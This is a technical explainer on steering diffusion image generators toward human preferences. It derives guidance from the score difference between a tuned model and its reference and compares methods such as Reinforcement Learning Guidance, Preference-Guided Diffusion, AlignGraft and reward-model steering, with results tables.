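# Combining a preference-tuned diffusion model with a separate reward model during sampling

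## Diffusion sampling and the two kinds of reward

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Many text-to-image systems work this way, and roboticists use the same kind of model to produce robot actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers call either kind of generator a policy. A model trained on a large collection of images imitates that collection, including its flaws, so developers often then tune it on human judgements about which of two images is better. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3 was tuned this way.

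Human preferences can influence sampling through a comparison of the tuned model with the reference model, which is the same model before tuning, or through a separate reward model, a network that takes a finished image and returns a number. An engineer can also use both. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a reason to do so, because tuning converts reward feedback into training data and can lose information, whereas a method that acts during sampling uses the feedback directly. They add the condition that the feedback should be highly accurate.

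### From noise to a sample

Training starts by spoiling good data. Take a clean image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ between 0 and $T$, and mix the image with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon .$$

As $t$ rises, noise makes up more of $x_t$, and at $t = T$ almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives $x_t$, the level $t$ and usually a text prompt $c$, and is trained to predict $\epsilon$ by minimizing the squared error.

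To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process. It draws $x_T$ from pure noise, uses the network to compute a slightly cleaner $x_{T-1}$, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. In the standard version, the mean of the next state is a weighted combination of the current state and the network's current estimate of the finished image, and the sampler adds a little fresh noise to that mean. Other samplers leave out the fresh noise and solve a differential equation, so the starting noise alone determines the result. A typical image passes through 20 to 50 intermediate states, according to *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023).

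Most guidance methods work on a quantity called the score. Write $p_t(x_t)$ for the density of noisy samples at level $t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)$: a vector with one entry per coordinate of the sample, pointing towards regions where noisy samples are more common. The network estimates it without any extra work, because the score equals the predicted noise divided by $-\sigma_t$. An identity known as Tweedie's formula, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, place at the centre of the link between scores and denoising, then turns the score into the clean estimate:

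$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2 \, \nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(x_t)}{\alpha_t} .$$

So one forward pass yields the noise, the score and the clean estimate. The clean estimate is an average over every clean image that could have produced $x_t$. Early in sampling there are many such images, so their average is a blur that resembles none of them. As sampling proceeds, fewer candidates remain and the average starts to look like a picture.

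Flow models learn a velocity field that carries noise to data along a smooth path. For the Gaussian mixing above, a closed-form formula converts the velocity into the score, so most of what follows also applies to flow models.

### Classifier-free guidance

A prompted model often follows its prompt too loosely. By Bayes' rule, the score of images given a prompt splits into two terms:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \nabla \log p_t(c \mid x_t) .$$

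The second term is the direction in which the prompt becomes more probable. An early method, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier on noisy images to supply it, and then multiplied it by a chosen strength. Classifier-free guidance gets the same term by subtraction. During training, the developers replace the prompt with an empty one at random, typically a tenth of the time, so that a single network learns both the prompted and the unprompted score. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network twice and combines the outputs with a guidance scale $\gamma$:

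$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) + \gamma \left[ \nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_t(x_t) \right] .$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the sampler doesn't use the prompt, and at $\gamma = 1$ it uses the prompted score unchanged. Above 1 it extrapolates past the prompted score, which usually makes the samples match the prompt more closely but vary less.

The mixture is meant to sample from the distribution $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$, but does so only approximately when $\gamma$ exceeds 1. The formula raises the prompt's probability to the power $\gamma$ separately at each noise level. Exact sampling would require raising it to that power on clean images and then adding noise, which gives a different result. The same error appears whenever a sampler adds scores at noisy states, including when it extrapolates the difference between a tuned model and its reference.

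### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

Preference tuning has two aims that pull against each other: raise the reward, and stay close to the reference model. The standard objective puts both in one expression. For a prompt $c$, a reward $r(c,x)$ and a candidate distribution $p$,

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[ r(c,x) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\!\left( p \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} \right) .$$

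The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \left( p/p_{\mathrm{ref}} \right)$ over samples from $p$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve this in a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

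$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[ \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} - \frac{r(c,x)}{\beta} \right] .$$

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the denominator by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The product $p_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ is not yet a probability density, since it need not integrate to one. Dividing it by its own integral, $Z(c) = \int p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c) \exp(r(c,x)/\beta)\, dx$, makes it one:

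$$p^{*}(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)} \, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c) \exp\!\left( \frac{r(c,x)}{\beta} \right) .$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^{*}) - \log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $p = p^{*}$. The optimum is therefore a tilted distribution, the reference density reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

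A low $\beta$ concentrates the model on a few high-reward outputs and amplifies any error in the reward just as strongly. Suppose two images are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal model is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce the higher-reward image. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

### The implicit reward

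Taking logarithms of the optimum and rearranging gives

$$\log \frac{p^{*}(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} = \frac{r(c,x)}{\beta} - \log Z(c) .$$

The left-hand side is the implicit reward. Computing it requires only the densities of two generators, not a reward network. Rafailov and colleagues multiply it by $\beta$, which restores the units of the original reward. Without this factor, the log-ratio is in units of $r/\beta$, so its size depends on how strongly the developers regularised the tuning. Anyone who adds the log-ratio to another reward model's output has to account for this.

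The constant that drops out is $\log Z(c)$. It is infeasible to compute because it integrates over all possible images, but it depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when comparing two images for the same prompt, and its gradient with respect to the image is zero. It does not cancel across prompts, so an implicit reward of 3 for a picture of a horse and 2 for a picture of a bridge is not evidence that the horse picture is better.

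The identity holds for the ideal distribution $p^{*}$, which is derived by letting $p$ range over every possible distribution. A real tuned model is a network of fixed size, trained for a finite number of steps on a finite set of comparisons, so it may not reach $p^{*}$. Uehara and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where optimisation and approximation errors separate the trained model from its theoretical target. Tuning without a KL penalty also breaks the identity, because the objective then has no $\beta$ to divide by. In all these cases, the log-ratio of a real model is still well defined and is exactly the reward for which that model would have been optimal, but it may not be the reward that people's choices expressed.

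Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, show the failure on a two-dimensional problem. They drew points from eight Gaussian clusters, labelled half the clusters good and half bad, and tuned a small diffusion model on random good–bad pairs. The tuned model did not match the ideal distribution, and with longer training it overfitted and collapsed onto part of the data. The experiment tested only the tuned model, without a reward model, and the data were far simpler than photographs. Still, if the log-ratio can be wrong in this simple case, there is little reason to trust the identity for a large model without checking it.

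### Learning from pairs

People find it easier to pick the better of two images than to give one image a mark. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards. It assumes that the probability of preferring image $x^{w}$ to image $x^{l}$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x^{w} \succ x^{l} \mid c) = S\!\left( r(c,x^{w}) - r(c,x^{l}) \right), \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}} .$$

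Two samples with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward sample is preferred 73 per cent of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so an unknown constant added to every reward for the same prompt does not affect them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, substitutes $\beta$ times the log-ratio for $r$ in this formula. The constant cancels, so the probability of each recorded choice depends only on the tuned and reference densities. Training maximises that probability without fitting a separate reward model.

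For language models the recipe is straightforward, because a language model can compute the probability of a text. A diffusion model has no cheap way to compute the density of an image: that would mean integrating over every denoising path that ends in it. Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO gets round the obstacle in several moves, which Lai and colleagues lay out:

1. It compares whole denoising paths instead of finished images. Both models start from the same pure noise, so the log-ratio for a path is a sum of log-ratios for its single steps.
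2. It replaces the sum with one step drawn at random and multiplied by $T$. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the result is an upper bound on the original loss.
3. It obtains the noisy state by adding noise to the finished image, because the true path behind a stored image is unknown.
4. Each denoising step is Gaussian, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is a squared distance. The log-ratio for a step therefore becomes a difference between two prediction errors.

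Let $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stand for the noise predictions of the tuned and reference models, and define the excess error of the tuned model as

$$\Delta(x_t) = \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2 - \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2 .$$

With a positive weight $a_t$ for the noise level, the Diffusion-DPO loss, in the form that Jiang and colleagues use, is

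$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log S\!\left( -\beta T a_t \left[ \Delta(x_t^{w}) - \Delta(x_t^{l}) \right] \right) \right] .$$

The loss falls as the tuned model's denoising improves more, relative to the reference model, on the preferred image than on the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can also fall when the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected one.

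The function $S$ shrinks the update for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. Lai and colleagues end their derivation with a simpler surrogate that drops $S$ and minimises the weighted difference of errors, so it no longer shrinks those updates. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the corresponding weighting in language models could make the model degenerate.

Yang and colleagues addressed the same problem differently, by treating each denoising step as a separate decision, because they estimated that applying DPO to whole denoising sequences would need more than 100 gigabytes of GPU memory. In their method, D3PO, they interpret the log-ratio for one step as that step's long-run value. Their published formula omits the normalising constant, which for a single step depends on the current noisy state as well as the prompt. Two images usually pass through different noisy states,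 so the constant need not cancel between them. When the constant is included, the ideal log-ratio for a step measures how much that step changed the expected reward, rather than its long-run value.

### Explicit reward models

An explicit reward model applies Bradley–Terry in the ordinary way. A network $r_\phi(c,x)$ takes a prompt and a finished image and returns one number. The training data are triples of a prompt, a preferred image and a rejected image, and the loss, as Liu and colleagues give it, is

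$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log S\!\left( r_{\phi}(c,x^{w}) - r_{\phi}(c,x^{l}) \right) \right] .$$

Each update raises the preferred image's score and lowers the rejected image's, with larger changes the worse the model had ranked the pair. The preference labels can come from people or from another AI system.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are three widely used models of this kind for text-to-image generation. Jiang and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic v2 contains roughly 900,000 image pairs from 58,000 prompts, and that HPDv3 contains 1.17 million annotated pairs. They tuned their models on these datasets and evaluated the results with PickScore and HPSv2, among others. Pick-a-Pic and PickScore come from the same research project, so an implicit and an explicit reward can come from closely related judgements. When they do, agreement between them is weaker confirmation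 than it would be if the judgements were independent.

### What is available at a noisy state

A sampler has to act while the image is still noisy, and an explicit reward model has a meaningful output only for a finished one. Yang and colleagues observe that rewarding an intermediate state close to pure noise would be exceptionally hard even for a human expert. The right quantity at a noisy state is the one that Uehara and colleagues call the soft value function:

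$$v_t(x_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[ \exp\!\left( \frac{r(c,x_0)}{\beta} \right) \,\middle|\, x_t \right],$$

where the average runs over all the images that the reference model might still produce from $x_t$. Suppose two endings are equally likely, with rewards 0 and 2, and $\beta = 0.5$. The plain average reward is 1 and the soft value is about 1.66, because the exponential gives more weight to the better ending. Computing $v_t$ exactly would require finishing the image in every possible way, so practical methods approximate it. The common shortcut applies the reward model to the clean estimate, and both reward gradients and particle steering can rest on it. Early in sampling that means scoring a blur.

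An ideally tuned model contains the same quantity already. Adding noise to the tilted distribution and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log p^{*}_t(x_t \mid c) - \nabla \log p_{\mathrm{ref},t}(x_t \mid c) = \frac{1}{\beta} \nabla v_t(x_t) .$$

The left-hand side is the score difference. Computing it takes one forward pass through each of the two models at the same noisy state, or two each if both use classifier-free guidance. It requires no gradient through a reward network and no estimate of the clean sample, and it is defined at every noise level. With real models, the accuracy of the tuning limits its accuracy, and dividing by $\sigma_t$ to convert noise predictions into scores magnifies small errors near the end of sampling.

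For a finished image, by contrast, the explicit reward is easier to compute. A reward model scores the image in a single pass, while the implicit reward is the ratio of the image's densities under the two diffusion models, and both densities take a lot of computation.

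## Guidance from the tuned model alone

If the score difference between a tuned model and its reference already supplies the gradient that a reward-guided sampler has to approximate, sampling with both models may not require a reward model. Several recent methods use this idea. In most of their experiments, the developers used reward models only to train some of the tuned models and to grade the finished images, so those results reflect the effect of the implicit reward alone.

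### The rule and its weight

Suppose the tuning was too timid, and an engineer wants the distribution that a reward $w$ times as strong would have produced. Up to normalisation, that target is $p_{\mathrm{ref}} \exp(w r/\beta)$. The engineer may not have $r$, but the implicit-reward identity replaces $r/\beta$ with the log-ratio of the two models plus a constant, and the constant disappears into the normalisation:

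$$p_w(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c) \left( \frac{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)} \right)^{w} = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x \mid c)^{1-w} \, p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x \mid c)^{w} .$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and writing $s$ for a model's score, gives the guidance rule:

$$s_w = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w \left( s_{\mathrm{tuned}} - s_{\mathrm{ref}} \right) .$$

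The sampler evaluates both scores at the current noisy state, combines them, and takes its ordinary step. The rule doesn't use $r$ or $\beta$. It has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with the tuned model in place of the prompted one. As in classifier-free guidance, combining noisy scores only approximates the clean target, except at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$.

Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, reach the rule from the other side. They begin with a reward-guided sampler, which adds $\eta$ times a reward gradient to the reference score, and substitute $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the reward. The two multipliers merge into one weight, $w = \eta\beta$. A sampler aiming at some other KL coefficient $\beta'$ would set $\eta = 1/\beta'$, so $w = \beta/\beta'$, or

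$$\beta' = \frac{\beta}{w} .$$

For an ideally tuned model, changing $w$ during sampling has the same effect as repeating the tuning run with KL coefficient $\beta/w$. At $w = 0$ that coefficient is infinite and the sampler reproduces the reference model. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the developers used, $w = 1$ returns the tuned model unchanged, and values above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty. In the earlier example, where the rewards of two images differ by 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model is 7.4 times as likely to produce the better image. Setting $w = 0.5$ lowers that factor to 2.7, and $w = 2$ raises it to about 55.

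Jin and colleagues checked the equivalence on a problem with a known answer. Their reference distribution on the number line had 70 per cent of its mass in a cluster around −2.5 and 30 per cent in one around 2.5. The reward was $0.1x$, and they tuned a small flow model with $\beta = 0.3$ by policy gradient, a method that makes high-reward samples more probable. The formula predicts that the right-hand cluster holds about 50 per cent of the samples at $w = 0.5$, 70 per cent at $w = 1$ and 93 per cent at $w = 2$. Histograms of the samples closely followed the predicted curves over a range of weights.

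Large models are less reliable above $w = 1$ because their log-ratio contains an error as well as a reward, and $w$ multiplies both. The product $p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-w} p_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{w}$ may also be impossible to normalise, which leaves no distribution to sample from. For example, if the reference is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the tuned model has the same mean but variance 2, the product is flat at $w = 2$ and cannot be normalised. If the tuned model is narrower than the reference, the product stays valid but narrows as $w$ grows, so the samples become more alike.

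### Three objections to steering by reward

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) gives the fullest argument for leaving out the reward model. The paper argues that reward-based steering has three drawbacks, which it calls timing, reach and anchoring.

The timing problem is that a reward model scores clean images, while a sampler needs a direction at every noise level. Engineers handle this by differentiating the reward through a blurry estimate of the clean image, scoring many candidates, or training a separate value function for each model and reward. An ideal pair of tuned and reference models needs none of these methods, because the log-ratio of their noisy densities already equals the soft value function divided by $\beta$, up to a constant. Xie and colleagues describe the tuning run as having done that computation in advance, at all noise levels at once. This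 is a strong point, but it depends on the assumption that tuning reached its optimum.

The objection that gradient guidance works with too few rewards depends less on theory. Gradient guidance needs a differentiable reward, and many useful rewards aren't differentiable. GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts about the number, colour and position of objects, grades images by running an object detector and checking its output against the prompt. A text-rendering reward uses character-recognition software to read the words in the image and counts the wrong letters. Reinforcement learning can use either reward because it needs only the scores, and the tuned model retains the effect of that training during sampling. Particle steering also needs only scores, but it has to call the reward repeatedly for every image, which rules out human raters, slow simulators and proprietary scorers that the deployer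 can't query.

Xie and colleagues claim that steering by the reward alone over-optimises because it lacks the KL constraint of tuning. This is the weakest of their three objections, because Uehara and colleagues define the target of reward guidance with the same KL penalty as tuning. In principle, then, both methods are anchored, and they differ in how closely their practical approximations follow that penalty. The pair's own KL penalty is also adjustable, with an effective coefficient of $\beta/w$. When Xie and colleagues raised $w$ far enough, a pair tuned on PickScore produced gaudy, over-saturated colours, and a pair tuned on GenEval put its objects on plain white backgrounds. Their results tables include no reward-steered sampler, so these objections rest on argument rather than direct comparison.

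### Reinforcement Learning Guidance

The simplest use of the rule is to amplify a model's own tuning. Jin and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning Guidance, although they also apply it to preference-optimised models. For human preferences, they used three public pairs of base and tuned models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned with DPO. SDXL, a larger model in the same series, was tuned with SPO, which applies preference optimisation step by step. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, was tuned with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each image's reward with those of other images for the same prompt. They sampled in 20 steps at 512 × 512 pixels, kept the classifier-free guidance scale fixed for each model, and rated the images with three automatic scorers.

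| Model and tuning | $w$ | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, DPO | 0 | 5.51 | −0.02 | 20.03 |
| | 1 | 5.61 | 0.20 | 20.39 |
| | 2.4 | 5.64 | 0.32 | 20.56 |
| SDXL, SPO | 0 | 6.10 | 0.72 | 21.66 |
| | 1 | 6.42 | 1.12 | 22.69 |
| | 1.4 | 6.48 | 1.14 | 22.71 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, GRPO | 0 | 5.97 | 0.99 | 21.75 |
| | 1 | 6.45 | 1.40 | 23.29 |
| | 2.2 | 6.64 | 1.39 | 23.58 |

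The benefit depends heavily on the pair of models. On SD 1.5, extrapolation added 0.12 to ImageReward, more than half the gain from tuning. On SDXL, it added almost nothing to ImageReward or PickScore.

For SD 3.5, the guided images at $w = 2.2$ beat the tuned model's on PickScore in 74 per cent of comparisons, but that model had been trained on PickScore. ImageReward, which was not used in the training, fell from 1.40 to 1.39. Aesthetic Score rose, so the gain was not confined to the training reward, but the higher PickScore could still reflect either better images or just more exploitation of the scorer's quirks. Jin and colleagues also concede that GRPO's optimum doesn't have the tilted form, so $\beta/w$ is at best an analogy for this pair.

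This ambiguity is smaller for rewards with a definite right answer. Guidance at $w = 1.4$ raised the GenEval score of a GRPO-tuned SD 3.5 Medium from 93.20 to 94.35 per cent; the untuned model scored 64.44. For text rendering, increasing $w$ from 1 to 2.8 raised accuracy from 88.6 to 93.0 per cent but lowered the Aesthetic Score from 5.20 to 5.00. Tuning had already lowered that score from 5.40. For filling masked regions of an image and drawing a given subject from reference photographs, guidance improved on the tuned model by about 3 per cent or less on each metric.

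The largest effect was on JPEG file size. Jin and colleagues used two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one tuned to produce small files and the other large ones, and sampled 180 images of 45 kinds of animal at each weight. The first model's files averaged 45 per cent of the size of the untuned model's, and 18 per cent at $w = 1.6$. The second model's files averaged 135 per cent, which rose to 143 per cent at $w = 1.6$ and fell to 137 per cent at $w = 3$.

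### Preference-Guided Diffusion

Jiang and colleagues use the same rule for a different purpose, to limit the overfitting they saw in DPO. They tuned SDXL and SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 for only 2,000 steps, at an effective learning rate about a twentieth of the one in the original Diffusion-DPO work, then used $w$ to enlarge the small change that resulted. When tuning has barely moved a network's parameters, its output changes almost in proportion to the move. Multiplying the score difference by $w$ is therefore roughly like moving the parameters $w$ times as far in the same direction, without further training on the pairs.

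In their second design they drop the DPO loss. They train one copy of the base model on the preferred images and another on the rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss and for only 500 steps, and subtract the two during sampling:

$$s = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + w \left( s_{+} - s_{-} \right) .$$

DPO trains a single network to move away from rejected images, whereas here each network only learns to imitate its training images, and the move away from rejected ones happens during sampling. The difference between the networks still encodes a preference. If the two images in each training pair are drawn independently from the same pool, $p_{+}/p_{-}$ is the odds that an image would be preferred to a random one from that pool. These odds rise with the image's Bradley–Terry reward but don't equal it. Training also uses no KL coefficient, so $\beta/w$ has no meaning for this variant and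 $w$ only sets the guidance strength.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method's image outscored the untuned model's image for the same prompt. They used 424 Pick-a-Pic test prompts and 1,632 Parti-Prompts, a general text-to-image benchmark, with six automatic scorers. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Method | SDXL | SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO model alone | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Preference-Guided Diffusion | 70.3 | 63.7 |
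| Positive-minus-negative variant | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| MaPO model alone | 60.8 | – |
| KTO model alone | – | 69.9 |
| SPO model alone | 76.9 | 61.0 |

MaPO tunes on preference pairs without a reference model, and KTO learns from like-or-dislike labels on single images. On SD 1.5, Preference-Guided Diffusion did no better than the DPO model, and the KTO model beat both of the guided designs. On SDXL, the SPO model beat them comfortably. Jiang and colleagues treat SPO separately from the direct comparison because it trains additional reward models during training. The separation is methodologically reasonable, but it matters little to someone choosing a sampler.

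The comparison with DPO is also weak because the DPO models were public checkpoints from other researchers, trained with a different learning rate. The five-point advantage on SDXL therefore combines the effects of gentler training and guidance. In a separate experiment with a newer dataset, HPDv3, the guided designs again did better than DPO. After training on its high-quality subset, SDXL scored 8.03 on HPSv3 with DPO, 9.46 with Preference-Guided Diffusion and 10.05 with the positive-minus-negative variant. Jiang and colleagues also report that at a given reward their samples were more varied than DPO's and closer to the base model's distribution.

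Running two networks doubles the sampling time. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training a single network to reproduce the output of the positive-minus-negative variant, and the distilled model still outperformed the other tuned models they compared. However, the distilled network is trained for one value of $w$, so the guidance strength can no longer be adjusted.

The model that generates the image doesn't have to be the one from which the tuning started. With other tuned models in place of the reference, guidance raised the average win rate from 65.2 to 74.8 per cent for the DPO-tuned SDXL, and from 76.9 to 80.6 per cent for the SPO-tuned SDXL, or to 82.2 per cent with the positive-minus-negative variant.

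### AlignGraft: a small pair guides a large model

Xie and colleagues build on that freedom to avoid the cost of tuning large models. In their method, AlignGraft, a small model and its tuned version supply the score difference, and a larger model that nobody has tuned for the reward generates the image. The target is the large model's distribution tilted by the small pair's implicit reward:

$$p_{\mathrm{large}}(x \mid c) \left( \frac{p_{\mathrm{small,tuned}}(x \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{small,ref}}(x \mid c)} \right)^{w} .$$

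All three are flow models, which output velocities $v$ instead of scores. With the mixture $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, the conversion is

$$s = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v}{t} .$$

The coefficients depend on the noise level and not on the network. Subtracting the small pair's scores removes $x_t$, and converting the result back to a velocity removes the remaining factor, which leaves

$$v = v_{\mathrm{large}} + w \left( v_{\mathrm{small,tuned}} - v_{\mathrm{small,ref}} \right) .$$

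The subtraction is also why the small model's poor image quality does little harm. It cancels whatever the two small models have in common, so if tuning changed nothing, the large model's output stays the same.

Xie and colleagues call the transfer exact, which is true for one sampling step with fresh noise. Over a whole trajectory, it involves two approximations. First, composing the models at each noise level isn't the same as composing them on clean images. Second, the small pair's ratio averages over the images that the *small* model might still produce, but the large model would finish the picture differently. The pair's difference is also unreliable when the large model reaches states that were rare in the pair's training.

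The main experiment used the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to guide the 8-billion-parameter Large version. The small model was tuned with GRPO in three separate versions, one each for PickScore, GenEval and text rendering. With the PickScore pair at $w = 3$, the large model's HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.307 to 0.336, while the small tuned model scored 0.332. The guided model also beat the small tuned model on Aesthetic Score and PickScore, but Xie and colleagues don't list ImageReward among the metrics on which they claim it won.

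With $w = 2$, guidance raised the large model's GenEval score from 0.68 to 0.90. Most of the gain came from placing objects correctly, which rose from 0.28 to 0.91. However, the small tuned model scored 0.93 by itself, so it would be the better choice for anyone who cared only about GenEval.

Xie and colleagues also used a pair made from FLUX.1-dev to guide FLUX.1-Krea, a related model of the same size. HPSv2.1 rose from 0.305 to 0.331. This gain was 70 per cent of what tuning had given FLUX.1-dev, and the result stayed below the tuned model's 0.346. For video, a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan pair raised the score of the 14-billion version from 0.229 to 0.284 on 100 prompts, slightly above the small tuned model's 0.278, with no loss in measured motion quality. The small Wan model had been tuned by sending reward gradients back through the sampler and stopping early, with no KL penalty, so Xie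 and colleagues treat the pair's score difference as a direction and not as a calibrated $r/\beta$. The improvement suggests that the rule can work even when the assumptions behind its derivation don't hold.

None of these comparisons includes a large model tuned directly on the reward, so we can't tell from them how much quality the shortcut loses. The three networks must share a latent space (the compressed representation in which these models denoise), text encoders and a noising process, so in practice they must come from one model family. The method also requires the tuned model's reference, which isn't always published. Each step needs three forward passes instead of one. Xie and colleagues call the overhead small, but if the computation per pass grows with parameter count, the SD 3.5 pair adds about 60 per cent to the total, the Wan pair adds about a fifth, and the FLUX pair triples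 it.

The reward is also fixed once the small model has been tuned. A user can strengthen or weaken its effect or switch to another pair of models, but a new reward requires another training run, even if a small one.

### Mixing tuned models and choosing the anchor

Diffusion Blend, a 2025 method by Cheng, Doudi and colleagues that Jin and colleagues cite as concurrent work, loosens that last restriction by using several tuned models. Each starts from the same reference and learns a different reward, and the user sets the mixture while sampling. In the notation above,

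$$s = s_{\mathrm{ref}} + \sum_i w_i \left( s_i - s_{\mathrm{ref}} \right),$$

which for ideally tuned models tilts the reference by $\sum_i w_i r_i / \beta_i$. If the weights add up to 1, the reference terms cancel and the result is a weighted average of the tuned models' scores. Equal weights don't give the rewards equal influence unless the developers also used equal KL coefficients and the rewards have comparable scales.

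Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*, generalise the rule once more. They separate three roles: an anchor, which generates the image; a favoured model $\rho$, towards which the sample should move; and an unfavoured model $\kappa$, from which it should move away. With any number of pairs, the guided score is

$$s = s_{\mathrm{anc}} + \sum_i w_i \left( s_{\rho_i} - s_{\kappa_i} \right) .$$

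The implicit reward of each pair of models is $\log(\rho_i/\kappa_i)$. The clean distribution behind the rule maximises the weighted sum of these rewards minus the KL divergence from the anchor. The other designs are special cases of this rule. Reinforcement Learning Guidance uses the reference model as both the anchor and the unfavoured model. The variant trained on preferred and rejected images also uses the reference model as the anchor, but trains both models in the pair. AlignGraft uses the large model as the anchor.

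The extra freedom allows the use of models that exhibit an unwanted trait. Hobbyists publish many of these, whereas models that reliably avoid a trait are hard to find. Lu and colleagues took a public SDXL add-on that imitates the Studio Ghibli film style, made it the unfavoured model, and used plain SDXL for the other two roles. On prompts that asked for the style by name, $w = 0.7$ suppressed it as much as a negative prompt did, according to a measure of style similarity. A classifier labelled the negative-prompt images as photographs, while the guided images remained illustrations. A van Gogh pair needed $w = 3.1$ to match its negative prompt, and neither method produced photographs in that case. The log-ratio of such a pair is a valid likelihood ratio, but it is not based on anyone's recorded preferences.

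For ordinary quality, the single-pair results are modest. Lu and colleagues used 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts and chose the weight on separate validation prompts. SFT means fine-tuning with the ordinary denoising loss, on preferred images (SFT⁺) or rejected ones (SFT⁻). The PickScore averages were:

| Base model | Favoured model | Unfavoured model | Base alone | Favoured alone | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
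| SDXL | DPO | base | 22.11 | 22.41 | 22.48 |
| SDXL | SFT⁺ | base | 22.11 | 22.34 | 22.33 |
| SDXL | SFT⁺ | SFT⁻ | 22.11 | 22.34 | 22.43 |
| SDXL | MaPO | base | 22.11 | 22.02 | 22.15 |
| SD 1.5 | KTO | base | 20.53 | 21.07 | 21.07 |

Replacing the base with a model trained on rejected images turned a tie into a small gain, and brought plain fine-tuning level with the DPO model's score of 22.41. For the KTO pair, the best weight was exactly 1, meaning that guidance did not improve on the tuned model. On a different set of prompts, from ImageRewardDB, the DPO pair scored 1.03 on ImageReward, compared with 1.04 for the DPO model and 0.91 for the base. Lu and colleagues chose a default weight of 0.75 for SDXL. For a tuned model paired with its own reference, this weight moves the result back towards the reference, whereas extrapolating away from the reference helped in most of Jin and colleagues'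 tests.

Lu and colleagues have also combined pairs with particle steering by an explicit reward, and composed five pairs at once. Both methods need a suitable model that has already been trained. No such model existed for controlling how red an image was, so they took 1,000 Pick-a-Pic images, brightened the red channel in one copy and dimmed it in another, and fine-tuned SDXL on each. At $w = 3$, the resulting directions moved the redness score from 5.8 up to 9.4 or down to 2.1, and the images matched their prompts less well in both cases. Each model took 1,000 training steps, although the redness score is one line of arithmetic on the average pixel values.

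## Guidance from the reward model alone

The main attraction of an explicit reward is that an engineer who already has that formula can use it to steer the plain reference model and skip both training runs. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that tuning requires access to the generator's weights, training data for the particular reward, a lot of computation, and another round of optimisation whenever the reward changes. With steering, an operator can replace ImageReward with a program that reads the lettering in an image, set a different weight for each prompt, or drop a faulty scorer, and the next image reflects the change.

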